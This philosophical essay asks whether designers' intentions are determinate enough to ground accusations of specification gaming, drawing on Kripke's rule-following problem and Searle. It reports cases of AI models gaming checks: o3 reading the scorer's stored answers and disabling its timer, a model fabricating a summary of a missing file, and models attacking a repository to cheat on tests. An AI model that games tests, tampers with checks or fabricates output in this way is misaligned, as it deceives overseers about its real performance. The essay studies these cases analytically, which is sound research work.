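# Whether Designers' Intentions Are Determinate Enough to Support Accusations of Specification Gaming

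## What an accusation of specification gaming claims

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies a task as written but does not achieve what the person who wrote it wanted. Many researchers call it reward hacking, and some call it cheating. Known cases range from a simulated robot arm that turned a toy brick upside down to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, apparently to cheat on tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026) lists that attack among the year's escalating examples. Anyone who applies the label also claims that the person who wrote the task intended something and that the behaviour was not what they intended. Yet that person had often never thought of the behaviour, which raises the question of what could make the claim true.

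### Rewards and stand-ins

Most of the classic cases come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as high a numerical score as it can. The program is the agent. At each step it receives a description of its surroundings and produces an action, the surroundings change in response, and a formula called the reward function turns the situation and the action into a number. The agent's policy is the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does, and training consists of adjusting that rule. In the notation of Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, the agent observes a state $x_t$ at time $t$ and produces an action $u_t = \pi(x_t; \theta)$, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training looks for the parameters that maximise

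$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\, r(x_t, u_t)\right]$$

which is the average total reward, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The designer, meaning whoever sets the task, has a purpose, and that purpose enters the expression only through $r$. If $r$ is a poor rendering of it, nothing else in the formula makes up the loss.

Designers sometimes can't directly reward what they want, either because it happens too rarely for an agent to learn from or because nobody can define it precisely (a suitably polite tone, for instance). *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem of rarity with NetHack, a dungeon game whose final goal is so hard to reach that rewarding it alone gives an agent nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore train agents on the game's running score, which is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in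 that usually correlates with what the designer wants. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

Designers also leave the method open on purpose. Sutton and Barto advise in *Reinforcement Learning* that a goal should specify what to achieve and leave the method to the agent. Much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that it can find solutions its users do not know, so an unforeseen solution does not by itself give a designer grounds for complaint.

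### The brick and the boat

Popov and colleagues at DeepMind wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another, with 7.5 seconds for each attempt. The arm learned nothing from a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for everything else, because random movements almost never end in a stack. So the team rewarded steps along the way. One of their published schemes gave 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick, 0.25 for getting it at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for the stack. The 0.25 was meant to reward a grasp, since, according to the paper, the brick can be at that height only if the arm is holding it.

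While the team was still designing these rewards, the grasping component at one point used the wrong reference point on the brick. In the usual version of the story, from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face, so the arm flipped it over and collected the reward without stacking anything.

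Popov and colleagues mention the flip in only part of a sentence, in a short list of "unexpected failure cases". The same list includes an agent that did not stack the bricks at all, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the reward for stacking arrived. In retelling the flip case, Krakovna and colleagues judge the flip against the goal of stacking, whereas the faulty component existed to reward grasping, a step towards stacking. The flip achieves neither, so the difference does not matter here, but it shows that "what the designer intended" may refer to more than one thing even in the textbook example.

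The other stock example is a boat-racing video game, CoastRunners, which OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and trained an agent on it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The game's makers wrote the scoring rule, but the researchers are the designers here because they chose to use it as a reward.

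### What the definitions say

The current use of the term goes back to Krakovna and colleagues, who define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already described solutions "valid in some literal sense" that do not meet the designer's intent, and had pointed out that from the agent's side such an exploit is simply how the environment works. A 2018 post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, acknowledged that the category was "somewhat vague" and limited it to clear hacks, excluding solutions that are merely poor.

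In 2026, Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, write that reward hacking occurs when an agent discovers "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". This definition concerns the agent's method, whereas the 2020 definition concerns the failure to achieve an intended outcome. The change makes no difference for the flipped brick, but it could make a large difference in other cases, because "unintended" can mean only that nobody had planned it.

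In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Players conventionally made that kind of move on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth, and onlookers suspected that the operator had made a mistake. No one at DeepMind had planned the move, so in the weak sense it was an unintended way to win, but Dharna and colleagues present it as a triumph. This is consistent with their view that reward hacking exposes a mismatch between the specification and the behaviour the designers intended. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, and the move helped it win.

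So the charge needs the strong sense of "unintended". The behaviour has to be contrary to intention, that is, ruled out by what the designer intended. Lack of foresight does not establish that. Call a situation or behaviour that the designer never thought about when writing the specification an unconsidered case. The designer's intention may cover such a case and allow it, as with Move 37, or cover it and exclude it, as people say of the flip. It may also do neither, and then the behaviour is outside intention. (Krakovna and colleagues themselves place Move 37 and the flip on one spectrum and say they have no objective way to tell such solutions apart.)

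"Undesired" also differs from "unintended", though some authors use the two words interchangeably. People can dislike a result when they see it even if nothing they had intended ruled it out.

### Three claims in one

To accuse a system of gaming its specification is to assert three things:

1. The system satisfied the specification.
2. The designer intended something.
3. The behaviour fell short of what the designer intended.

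Whether a system satisfied its specification depends on the specification's code or text and on what the system did. In the Lego case, anyone with the reward function and a recording of the arm could check it. Requiring that the specification be satisfied excludes other kinds of failure. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe systems that pursue the wrong goal although the designer rewarded the right thing, and they treat this as a separate problem.

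The check is harder when a task has both written instructions and a scoring program. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by an organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions a task whose instructions allowed only a small set of programming operations. Models often used forbidden operations, the scorer often failed to detect this, and the scores were very high. These models satisfied the scoring program but violated the written instructions, so whether they "satisfied the specification" depends on which one "specification" refers to. METR left the task out of a count because it was unclear what should be considered hacking.

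There is rarely any doubt that the designer intended something. Popov and colleagues, for example, state their task in print. It is harder to say how much the intention contained and what kind of fact gives it that content. That fact might be a thought the designer had at the time, the answer the designer would have given to a question, or the shared understanding of what a boat race is. These may differ. A designer can also have several aims at once. OpenAI had put CoastRunners into an internal benchmark for learning systems, and the circling boat did rather well for that purpose. Krakovna and colleagues remark that when a game is meant to test learning algorithms, it does not matter whether the agent wins through a loophole.

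The claim of shortfall is true when the intention rules the behaviour out, so any uncertainty about what the intention contained makes the claim uncertain too. The flip seems an easy case, because a brick upside down on the table is not stacked on anything. Suppose instead that the arm had learned to flick the red brick into the air so that it landed squarely on the other one. The bricks would have been stacked, and the arm would have received the full reward for stacking. But the team was studying dexterous manipulation with real robots in view, and it counted grasping among the skills the task required. Nobody had to decide whether the flick was contrary to the team's intention or just not covered by it, because it never happened, and the published reward function does not settle the matter.

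### Whose intention counts

The brick and the boat are both examples from training, but most recent accusations don't concern training. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two phenomena called reward hacking. In one, training reinforces behaviour that the developers would have preferred the reward function not to reward. The specification is the training reward, and the relevant intention is the developer's. In the other, a user gives a finished model a task in a prompt and the model cheats on it. The specification is some check the model knows about, such as a set of tests, and the relevant intention is the user's.

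Exploiting a reward and cheating on a task often occur together, since a model rewarded for cheating in training may go on cheating afterwards, but either can occur alone. A model that learns to flatter people because its reward function scores flattery too highly has exploited the reward without cheating on any task. A model can also learn to cheat from documents about cheating, with no faulty reward involved.

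METR's cases are of the prompted kind, and METR notes that the models it tested received no reward for their scores. In one case, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, which the system had already computed, and returned that answer. It also disabled the mechanism that would have let the scorer measure the time properly. METR then asked o3 whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no in all ten trials. The boat agent, by contrast, had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game represented and, as METR points out, could not have known that it was doing anything wrong.

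The model's answer is evidence of what it takes the user to want, but it doesn't settle what the user meant. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged its hacks to be in line with the user's intentions. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and it acknowledges that some models may have misunderstood what was permitted.

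Some definitions don't separate the developer's intentions from the user's. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as gaming if it scores highly and is "unintended by a model's developers or users". In one of their tests, a model is given a set of tasks, one of which has an empty file in place of its description. The prompt mentions that the checking code looks only for an answer to every task in roughly the right format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary of the missing article. Presumably neither a developer nor a user would want that. But if a user in a hurry wanted every field filled in and the developer wanted gaps reported, the model's action would count as gaming whichever of them it obeyed, because the other would not have intended it.

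These classifications can greatly change a model's measured ability. METR estimates how long a task a model can handle, in terms of the time a human would need. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how one treats the model's attempts at cheating.

### Not knowing, and nothing to know

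People who hesitate over an accusation of specification gaming may doubt that we can tell what the designer meant, or they may doubt that the designer meant anything in particular on the point at issue. These two doubts are easy to confuse.

Suppose Popov's team had decided that flicking the brick was unacceptable, written this in a notebook and then lost the notebook. An outsider with only the published paper could not tell whether a flick would count as gaming. The question would be underdetermined, meaning that the available evidence fits several answers, though one of them is correct. Finding the notebook would settle it. Now suppose the team never thought about flicking, and nothing in their plans, habits or shared understanding of the task bears on whether it was acceptable. The question would then be indeterminate, meaning that there is no correct answer for a notebook, interview or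 brain scan to reveal.

Researchers tend to describe the problem as one of knowing what designers intended. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker describes reward hacking as poor performance under an "unknown true reward function" that nobody can really write down. Formal definitions also start from such a function. Calling the function unknown assumes that it exists. That may be right, but we would expect the same difficulty in writing it down if parts of it were missing.

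METR found that on one programming task the agent often wrongly assumed that the answers were stored somewhere it could reach, and wrote code to read them. There were no answers to read. METR had the agent's code and knew the environment, but still found it unclear whether this was "actually 'cheating'". It decided to count the attempts as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit. The uncertainty here is about the word "cheating" more than anyone's intention, but the problem is similar because more evidence would not obviously have settled how to classify the attempts.

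If the designer's intention is only hard to discover, an accusation is already true or false, and the sensible response is to collect evidence and state a degree of confidence. If the intention is not specific enough to cover the behaviour, more evidence about the designer will not help, and a confident accusation goes beyond anything the designer meant. Failure to find the answer does not show that there is none, so someone who holds that designers' intentions are indeterminate needs an argument about what intentions are, as well as a list of cases in which people were unsure.

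When a system satisfies its specification in a way the designer never considered, what fact, if any, makes that behaviour contrary to the designer's intention? Does that fact hold for everyone, or only relative to whoever is judging?

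## The rule-following argument applied to a designer's intention

Perhaps no behaviour is ever contrary to a designer's intention, because nothing makes it true that a person meant one thing rather than another. The best-known argument for this is in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and Kripke drew it from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. He did not endorse it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he was expounding Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him.

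### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. (If you have, pick a bigger number. Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so some number is always big enough.) Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic now suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains along these lines:

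$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every sum you have done used numbers below 57, where plus and quus give the same answer. If you meant quus in the past, the answer that fits what you meant is 5, and you said 125 because you misunderstood what you had meant.

Kripke calls this suggestion wild and has no doubt that it is false. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is. He accepts that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anyone means by "plus". He questions only whether 125 is the right answer given what you mean by "+", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* distinguishes from arithmetical correctness.

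The sceptic lets you recall everything perfectly and cite any fact about your behaviour or your mind. If you still cannot find one that picks out plus, he concludes that there isn't one, and that even an omniscient God could not say which function you meant. He is therefore claiming that your meaning is indeterminate, which is stronger than claiming that the evidence underdetermines it. He begins with what you meant in the past only because he needs words with a present meaning to hold the conversation, but if you meant nothing definite then, the same is true now.

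Kripke makes two demands of any fact offered as an answer. It has to fix the correct response in every case, including cases you never thought about, and it has to show why you are justified in giving that response rather than guessing. Most philosophers accept the first demand but disagree about what the second requires. Some take it to require that meaning something by a word puts the speaker under an obligation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes, Kripke said in a 2021 seminar that he had only a conditional "ought" in mind, on which you should say 125 if you want to keep to what you meant. The conditional reading suits designers better, because the issue is which response to a flipped brick would fit the aim Popov's team had, not whether the word "stack" obliged the team to be displeased by it.

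### A rule for the Lego designer

The argument applies to intentions as directly as it does to words. Someone who intends to see a Sartre play on Wednesday fulfils the intention by going, not by staying at home to grade exams. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats this as the same relation that holds between a rule and its correct applications. Kripke states the puzzle in terms of intention in a passage that Sider reproduces in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*. He writes that if he is confident he intended "68 + 57" to denote 125, this cannot be because he gave himself that instruction, since he had given himself only a finite number of examples and this was not one of them.

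A designer is in the same position. Popov's team wanted a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another, and at one point the arm turned the red brick upside down instead. Let $C$ be the set of outcomes that the team had considered when it wrote the reward. Say that $C$ contains neat stacks, dropped bricks and bricks that the arm never touched, but no brick lying upside down on the table. Write $\text{stack}(o)$ for the ordinary verdict on an outcome $o$, success or failure. Now take a rival rule and call it "quack":

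$$\text{quack}(o) = \begin{cases} \text{success} & \text{if } o \notin C \text{ and the red brick lies upside down on the table} \\ \text{stack}(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two rules agree on every outcome the team had considered. The sceptic suggests that the team always intended the arm to quack, that "stack" in its notes and conversations meant quack, and that the flip was a success. On the sceptic's view, the team had lost track of its own intention when it later listed the flip as a failure.

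The sceptic can respond to the obvious objection that the team had excluded the flip in advance, because it regarded every outcome without a stack as a failure. The team had applied the words "every" and "stack" to only finitely many outcomes, so the sceptic can reinterpret both. Perhaps the team used "every outcome" to mean every outcome in $C$.

Kripke needed a large number to be sure of finding a new case, whereas accusations of gaming nearly always concern new cases. But the sceptic's notion of a new case is very broad. If the arm makes an ordinary, careful stack tomorrow from a position it has never been in, that outcome is also outside $C$, and some quack-like rule counts it as a failure. The argument therefore casts as much doubt on the claim that the team wanted an ordinary stack as on the claim that it did not want the flip.

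### What the designer could point to

The team might begin with its past use of the word: the attempts it had praised or rejected, the rewards it had drafted, the conversations about what the arm should do. All of this concerns outcomes in $C$, so it fits both rules. (Kripke has separate objections to appeals to what a person would have said about a new case.)

Next, the team might cite an instruction that its members had in mind. In Kripke's arithmetical example, the instruction for adding two numbers is to count out a heap of marbles for each, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic answers that by "count" you meant "quount", which gives the quus result for large heaps. If a Lego designer offers "the red brick rests on the other brick and touches nothing else", the sceptic will have a deviant reading of "rests on". The designer can go on defining terms forever, or can stop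 at an instruction that supposedly has only one reading, in which case the sceptic asks why it can't be reinterpreted like the others. Wittgenstein's own statement of the paradox is that any course of action can be made out to accord with a rule, and also to conflict with it.

A mental image doesn't determine what a designer intended either. Suppose one of the researchers pictured a red brick sitting squarely on another. The picture has a viewing angle and a shade of red, and perhaps no robot arm. Any real outcome will resemble it in some ways and differ in others, and the picture doesn't settle which resemblances count. Kripke also considers a distinctive feeling that might accompany meaning plus, known directly by introspection. But such a feeling doesn't sort outcomes into successes and failures.

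Simplicity looks more promising, because quack has a special clause and stack does not. Kripke objects that people know what they mean directly, without comparing hypotheses about their own past behaviour. Also, a simple hypothesis can be more probable than a complicated one only if there is some fact for it to be right about, and the sceptic denies that there is.

The philosopher David Lewis avoided this last difficulty in 1983 by making simplicity part of what constitutes the intention, rather than just evidence for it. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, he says that nothing in the person constitutes an intention to do different things in different cases. Adding is a way of going on as before, whereas quadding is "worse by a disjunction" and so less eligible to be what the person intends. Paul Boghossian, one of the main writers on Kripke's problem, sees no obvious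 notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. His doubt matters less for bricks, because their arrangement is a physical property. The worry about self-knowledge remains, since the researchers do not examine the structure of the world to learn what they meant.

Lewis's answer, if it is right, would rule out quack, but it would not obviously help with the imagined arm that flicks the brick through the air and lands it neatly on the other one. "Stack by any means" and "stack by picking up and placing" are both fairly natural rules without a special clause, so naturalness doesn't clearly favour either as what the team intended.

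The last candidate is a primitive state, one that cannot be explained in terms of anything else. On this view, meaning plus is such a state, and so is intending to stack. Kripke allows that this view may in a sense be irrefutable, but he calls it "desperate". It does not explain how a state in a finite mind could already cover endless cases nobody has thought of, or how a person could know directly what the state requires in each.

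If none of these facts determines what someone means, and there are no others that could, then in Kripke's words "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air". He also calls that conclusion "insane and intolerable", and his critics mostly agree that something has gone wrong but disagree about what.

### The community's agreement

Kripke offers a sceptical solution on Wittgenstein's behalf. It concedes that there is no such fact as the sceptic asked for, and gives a different account of what people are doing when they talk about meaning. We are entitled to say that Jones means addition by "+" if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in easy cases, and if his mistakes look like slips in our own procedure rather than like answering 5 to 68 + 57. Such talk is useful because, for example, someone buying five apples has reason to care whether the grocer counts the way everyone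 else does.

On this view, people are entitled to accuse the arm of specification gaming for flipping the brick. English speakers agree that a brick lying upside down on a table is not stacked on anything, and Popov's team used the word as they do. English speakers might well disagree about the flick, and if they did, nobody would be entitled to say flatly that it was contrary to what the team meant. This standard is workable and gives sensible results in both cases, but it makes the content of the designer's intention depend on how other people apply the designer's words.

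Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that in this kind of practice a community keeps correcting its members as new cases arise, whereas a benchmark is "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". A test suite that serves as a specification similarly records its author's judgments about the cases in it, and an exploit is generally something its author had not judged.

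Barman and colleagues also found that models that add almost perfectly at the lengths they were trained on collapse on longer numbers. This is empirical evidence about what the models learned. The plus/quus problem does not predict it, although they write that it does. Kripke's argument would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake, because that model's record would still be finite.

### Denying meaning while relying on it

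A common objection to the sceptical solution is that anyone who denies facts about meaning has to rely on them. Boghossian and Anandi Hattiangadi have both raised it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry divides the argument according to what the denier replaces those facts with.

Someone who holds that all statements about meaning are false but useful, as some philosophers hold about moral statements, relies on a distinction they cannot supply. The usefulness of these statements would come from a supporting rule, such as "say that Jones means addition only when his answers agree with ours". That requires a difference between following the rule and breaking it, but on this view all statements about following rules are false too.

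The other option is to hold that statements about meaning do not state facts. Some sentences plainly don't, such as Glenn's "Let's write a fugue!", which he uses correctly if he plans to write a fugue. But he might instead be using it correctly if he plans a fugue before a certain date and a novel after it. Something has to exclude this second possibility, and whatever does so seems to be a fact of the kind the theory has given up. Allan Gibbard, who defends a view of this type, replies that meaning may consist in some natural fact even though the claim that it does so is not itself a statement of natural fact. According to the encyclopedia, this reply is unconvincing because the plans in his theory already need definite content.

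The objection is strong against anyone who says "there are no facts about what designers mean, so no accusation of gaming is true", because that sentence has to mean something to count against the accusation. But the objection does not identify the fact the sceptic asked for, or show how many cases a designer's intention covers.

George Wilson reads the argument as refuting only one view of meaning, on which a speaker attaches a word in advance to a standard that settles every case. He suggests instead that what we mean gets settled over time. This is attractive for cases like the flick, where the team would probably have made up its mind on seeing the video. Critics reply that his view risks becoming a form of subjectivism. If whatever designers decide later settles what they meant, it is hard to see how they could ever be wrong about what they meant.

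### Meaning as something basic

Non-reductionists defend the appeal to a primitive state, which Kripke called desperate. They hold that facts about meaning and intention are real but have no explanation in more basic terms. Colin McGinn complains that the sceptic assumes, without argument, that such facts must reduce to facts of another kind. Boghossian thinks that Kripke would have to show what is wrong with irreducible facts about content, but never does.

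John McDowell and Barry Stroud think the sceptic's argument goes wrong at an earlier step. McDowell thinks the sceptic assumes that whatever is in a person's mind must be interpreted before anything can fit it or fail to fit it. We should reject that assumption, because each interpretation would then need another, without end. A researcher who intends the arm to stack bricks does not first have an inner object and then work out what it requires.

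According to the encyclopedia, this still leaves the plainer question of what makes standards of correct use possible at all. Some non-reductionists try to address it. Claudine Verheggen, for example, argues that a person can have thoughts only if she is aware that she might be mistaken, and that this awareness comes only from dealing with another person and a shared world.

Non-reductionism restores the ordinary judgment that the flip was contrary to the team's intention, since the team intended a stack and the flip was not one. But the view is equally compatible with a primitive intention to stack by any means and a primitive intention to stack by grasping, and it offers no way to tell which the team had, or whether it had either.

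### An argument that proves too much

Someone might appeal to Kripke to defend the robot arm against the accusation of specification gaming. They would argue that nobody can say what the team meant, but everybody can see that the arm did what the reward function specified.

The defender applies the sceptic's argument to the designer's intention, but it also applies to the specification and to the word "gaming". Part of the reward depended on getting the brick at least 3 cm above the table. People have applied "at least", "above" and the numerals to only finitely many cases, and a rule like quus would fit those cases too. The same is true of "gaming", which researchers have so far applied to finitely many cases involving boats, bricks and language models. If the argument works, "the arm satisfied its specification" is no more determinate than "the arm did not do what the team wanted", and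 the defender needs the first claim to be true.

*D'Amato, Kripke, and Legal Indeterminacy* (Pannier, 2000) examines a legal version of this dispute, in which the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato uses Kripke to argue that the law never requires any particular outcome. Pannier observes that if every outcome of a case is legally correct, then none is correct in the ordinary sense, just as a game that permits every move has no correct moves. An executioner who believed D'Amato's thesis would have to tell the prisoner that the law never requires anything and that the execution is an arbitrary result of the process. Pannier thinks that Kripke's argument fails. But even if it succeeds, it gives no more reason to doubt that a system gamed its specification than to doubt that someone breached a contract or got a sum wrong.

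There are ordinary reasons to doubt some accusations of gaming, and they don't depend on the rule-following argument. Popov's team may never have settled whether throwing the brick was acceptable, which would be a reason for doubt about the flick but not about the flip. This doubt depends on facts about the team, whereas Kripke's sceptical argument would be the same even if the team had discussed throwing at length.

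### Machines and their designers

One possible reply is that the rule-following problem doesn't arise for code, because words need interpreting but a computer just runs the reward function, and what happens when it does is a physical fact. Kripke discusses this idea in his book and in lectures from 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains the lectures.

The difficulty is that physical machines break down. A machine that jams on 68 + 57 and displays 5 has malfunctioned if it is an adding machine and worked correctly if it is a quadding machine, and its gears do not determine which it is. Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism* that, under an eccentric enough program, a stuck gear or a melted component could be doing exactly what it should, and a gear that turned freely could be the fault. Asking what the machine would do if it worked properly doesn't help,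 because "properly" assumes a program. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes this as a circle, because we can set breakdowns aside only if we know which function the machine computes, and we can't know that until we have set breakdowns aside. So malfunction is not a physical property of a machine. Burgess analyzes it as a relation between the machine and a program that someone takes it to be running.

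Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century pioneer of calculating engines, used to demonstrate something very like a quus machine. According to *Intention Is All You Need* (2024), his program counted 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 and then continued 102, 104, 106. A spectator might well have thought that it had broken. It hadn't, because Babbage had set it up to do that. (He was offering an explanation of miracles, as changes that God had programmed in advance.)

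Some commenters on Feser's essay objected that anyone who inspects a computer's circuits can work out what it will do with numbers it has never processed. They are right, but predicting the output doesn't settle whether the output is a fault. Another commenter described a pocket calculator that displays "Error" when a result is too large. It could be failing to add, or it could be correctly computing a function whose value at that point is "Error". The circuits are the same either way, so we would ask the manufacturer which it is.

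That is how people normally answer such questions. The computers we use did not fall from the sky, as Kripke puts it, and their designers had definite intentions about what they should compute. Kripke was attacking the theory that the mind is a program running on the brain, which can't use this answer because brains have no designer. In accusations of gaming, the supposedly hard fact about the specification also depends on somebody's intention. *Computational Intention* (Turner, 2020) illustrates this with a definition of the greatest common divisor and a short program. If we treat the definition as the program's specification and the two disagree, we change the program. If we find the program on a scrap of paper and use the definition as a theory of what it does, we change the definition. The definition is the same in both cases, and it is a specification only when someone gives it authority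 over the program.

So saying that the arm satisfied its specification implies that someone intended a certain formula to be the standard for the arm. But that intention can be very limited. The researchers needed only to decide to train the arm on this formula, which they could do without any view about flicks. Kripke's passage on machines shows that an accuser and a defender both rely on what designers intended, but not that designers' intentions are detailed enough to settle disputed cases.

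The argument also raises the problem of whose intention to consult. In *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* (2018), Buechner extends it to ordinary computers and asks in a note, without answering, which user gets to stipulate what a machine computes. The question has practical importance for CoastRunners, the boat-racing game. When the boat circled for points, the scoring code worked as the game's makers had written it to, but it didn't serve the purpose for which OpenAI's researchers were using it.

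### The Interpretation Problem

In *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, Badea and Artus (2021) apply to machines Wittgenstein's point that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. They argue that any rule or goal we give a machine is therefore open to endlessly many interpretations, and a capable machine may find one that is "not incorrect" but that we do not approve of. They call this the Interpretation Problem. Adding further rules doesn't solve it, because those need interpreting too. The danger grows with the machine's power to affect the world. They class specification gaming as a "mistake of intention", which is a mistake about goals or limits, rather than an "instrumental mistake", in which the machine has its facts wrong.

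Badea and Artus take their main example from American football. Players invented the flying wedge, in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule prohibited it, and it was very effective. It was also dangerous and dull, and the rule-makers banned it. Badea and Artus infer that people had been judging the rules by values that are not in the rules, such as skill and artistry. They propose that designers give machines values of this kind, such as the aim of being trusted, and convey them by example instead of by definition.

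Badea and Artus are persuasive about the limits of written rules. A designer who keeps adding prohibitions will still leave loopholes, as legislators know from tax law. But this is a different problem from Kripke's. Everybody could agree that a team using the wedge had scored a touchdown in the ordinary sense, and the complaint was that the rules allowed it to score that way. Badea and Artus also discuss Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that pursues the goal of collecting as many paperclips as possible, and suppose that it steals them. The things it steals are paperclips in the ordinary sense. Both cases involve a gap between a rule, read normally, and its purpose, and nobody could describe that gap if the rule had no normal reading.

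Badea and Artus also assume that "we" have values definite enough to separate acceptable interpretations from unacceptable ones. If no rule determines its own application, it is hard to see why a value such as artistry should. They accept that values are ambiguous and even welcome the ambiguity, because it lets a machine improvise. That may be a good way to build a machine, but it doesn't explain what made the wedge contrary to the spirit of football before anyone had objected to it.

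On that point they suggest both that the wedge made people realise how much they valued things they had taken for granted, and that a new tactic can teach people new values. These suggestions have different implications for the first team to use the wedge. If players and spectators already valued open, skilful play, that team acted contrary to the point of the game. If they came to value such play only after watching the wedge, the team did not go against any existing purpose, and the ban was a new decision about what football should be.

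## How an intention can cover a case nobody thought of

It is hard to say whether a tactic can go against the point of football before anyone has objected to it, but Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains an easier case of the same kind. In a remark printed beside section 70, someone tells Wittgenstein to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person protests, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether that person must have thought of excluding dice when he gave the order.

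An intention can surely exclude something the person never thought about. Most people who ask a visitor to entertain some children could truthfully protest that they didn't mean gambling, though hardly any of them would have thought about it beforehand.

### Meaning something without thinking of it

The speaker in the dice case did not mean gambling, even though he never considered it. This is a counterexample to a tempting argument against nearly every accusation of specification gaming. The argument is that because the designer never considered the behaviour, there is no fact about whether the designer meant to exclude it.

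Near the end of the first part of the book, Wittgenstein explains how this is possible. A teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding 2 means the pupil to write 1002 after 1000, and so on without end. The teacher can't have thought of every step, because there are infinitely many. The teacher can still correctly say "I meant you to write 1002", because meaning a step is not the same as thinking of it. Wittgenstein says we judge what someone meant by facts other than their thoughts at the time, such as that they have mastered arithmetic and taught the series in the usual way.

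Heal (1995), in *Wittgenstein and Dialogue*, reads Wittgenstein as holding that people with similar training apply a word confidently without consulting anything further, and that shared understanding rests on these shared responses. Wittgenstein is trying to remove the view that someone who understands a word in one way rather than another has an item before the mind, such as an image or a formula, that sets the standard for using the word correctly. Anyone who thinks of intentions as items of this kind will expect them to cover only the cases that the image covers.

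The dice example shows only that some unconsidered cases fall under an intention, not that all of them do. Suppose the visitor had taught the children to throw dice for buttons, which everyone returned at the end. The other person might protest in the same words, but it would be much less clear that he was reporting what he had meant. He might just have discovered that he dislikes seeing children bet. Most adults react in the same way to real gambling by small children, but their reactions to playing for buttons vary.

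Arulanantham (1998), in *Breaking the Rules?*, raises a related doubt about law. He accepts that Wittgenstein can explain how answers come to be correct in simple arithmetic and everyday talk, but argues that the explanation relies on features of those practices that law lacks, so it helps little with the statutes and constitutional clauses that appeal courts consider. Designers' tasks vary in the same way. "Put the red brick on the blue one" is everyday talk, and people who know English will agree about most of what a robot arm might do in response. "Write a fair summary of this dispute" is more like a constitutional clause, and the dice example gives a designer less support there.

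### What an order leaves unsaid

The philosopher John Searle (1978) argued in *Literal meaning* that the literal meaning of a sentence applies only against a background of assumptions the sentence does not state, so an order can exclude things its words don't mention. Recanati (2002) collects several of his examples in *The limits of expressibility*. A customer in a restaurant orders a steak with fried potatoes. He assumes the waiter will not deliver the meal to his house, stuff it into his pockets or bring it in a block of concrete. He says none of this and is speaking literally, but a waiter who served the steak in concrete would not have carried out the order.

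Searle makes the same point with the word "cut". You have not obeyed an order to cut the grass if you stab it with a knife, or an order to cut the cake if you run over it with a lawnmower. Searle denies that "cut" is ambiguous. What counts as cutting depends on what everyone assumes about grass and cakes, and those assumptions could be different. At a firm that sold strips of turf, slicing would be the right way to cut grass.

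According to Searle, nobody could write all these assumptions into the order, because there is no definite number of them and any sentence that states one depends on others. This fits what happens when designers repair a specification. In the Lego case, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. These additions exclude the flip, but they don't require the stack to still be standing a second later, a condition most people would take for granted.

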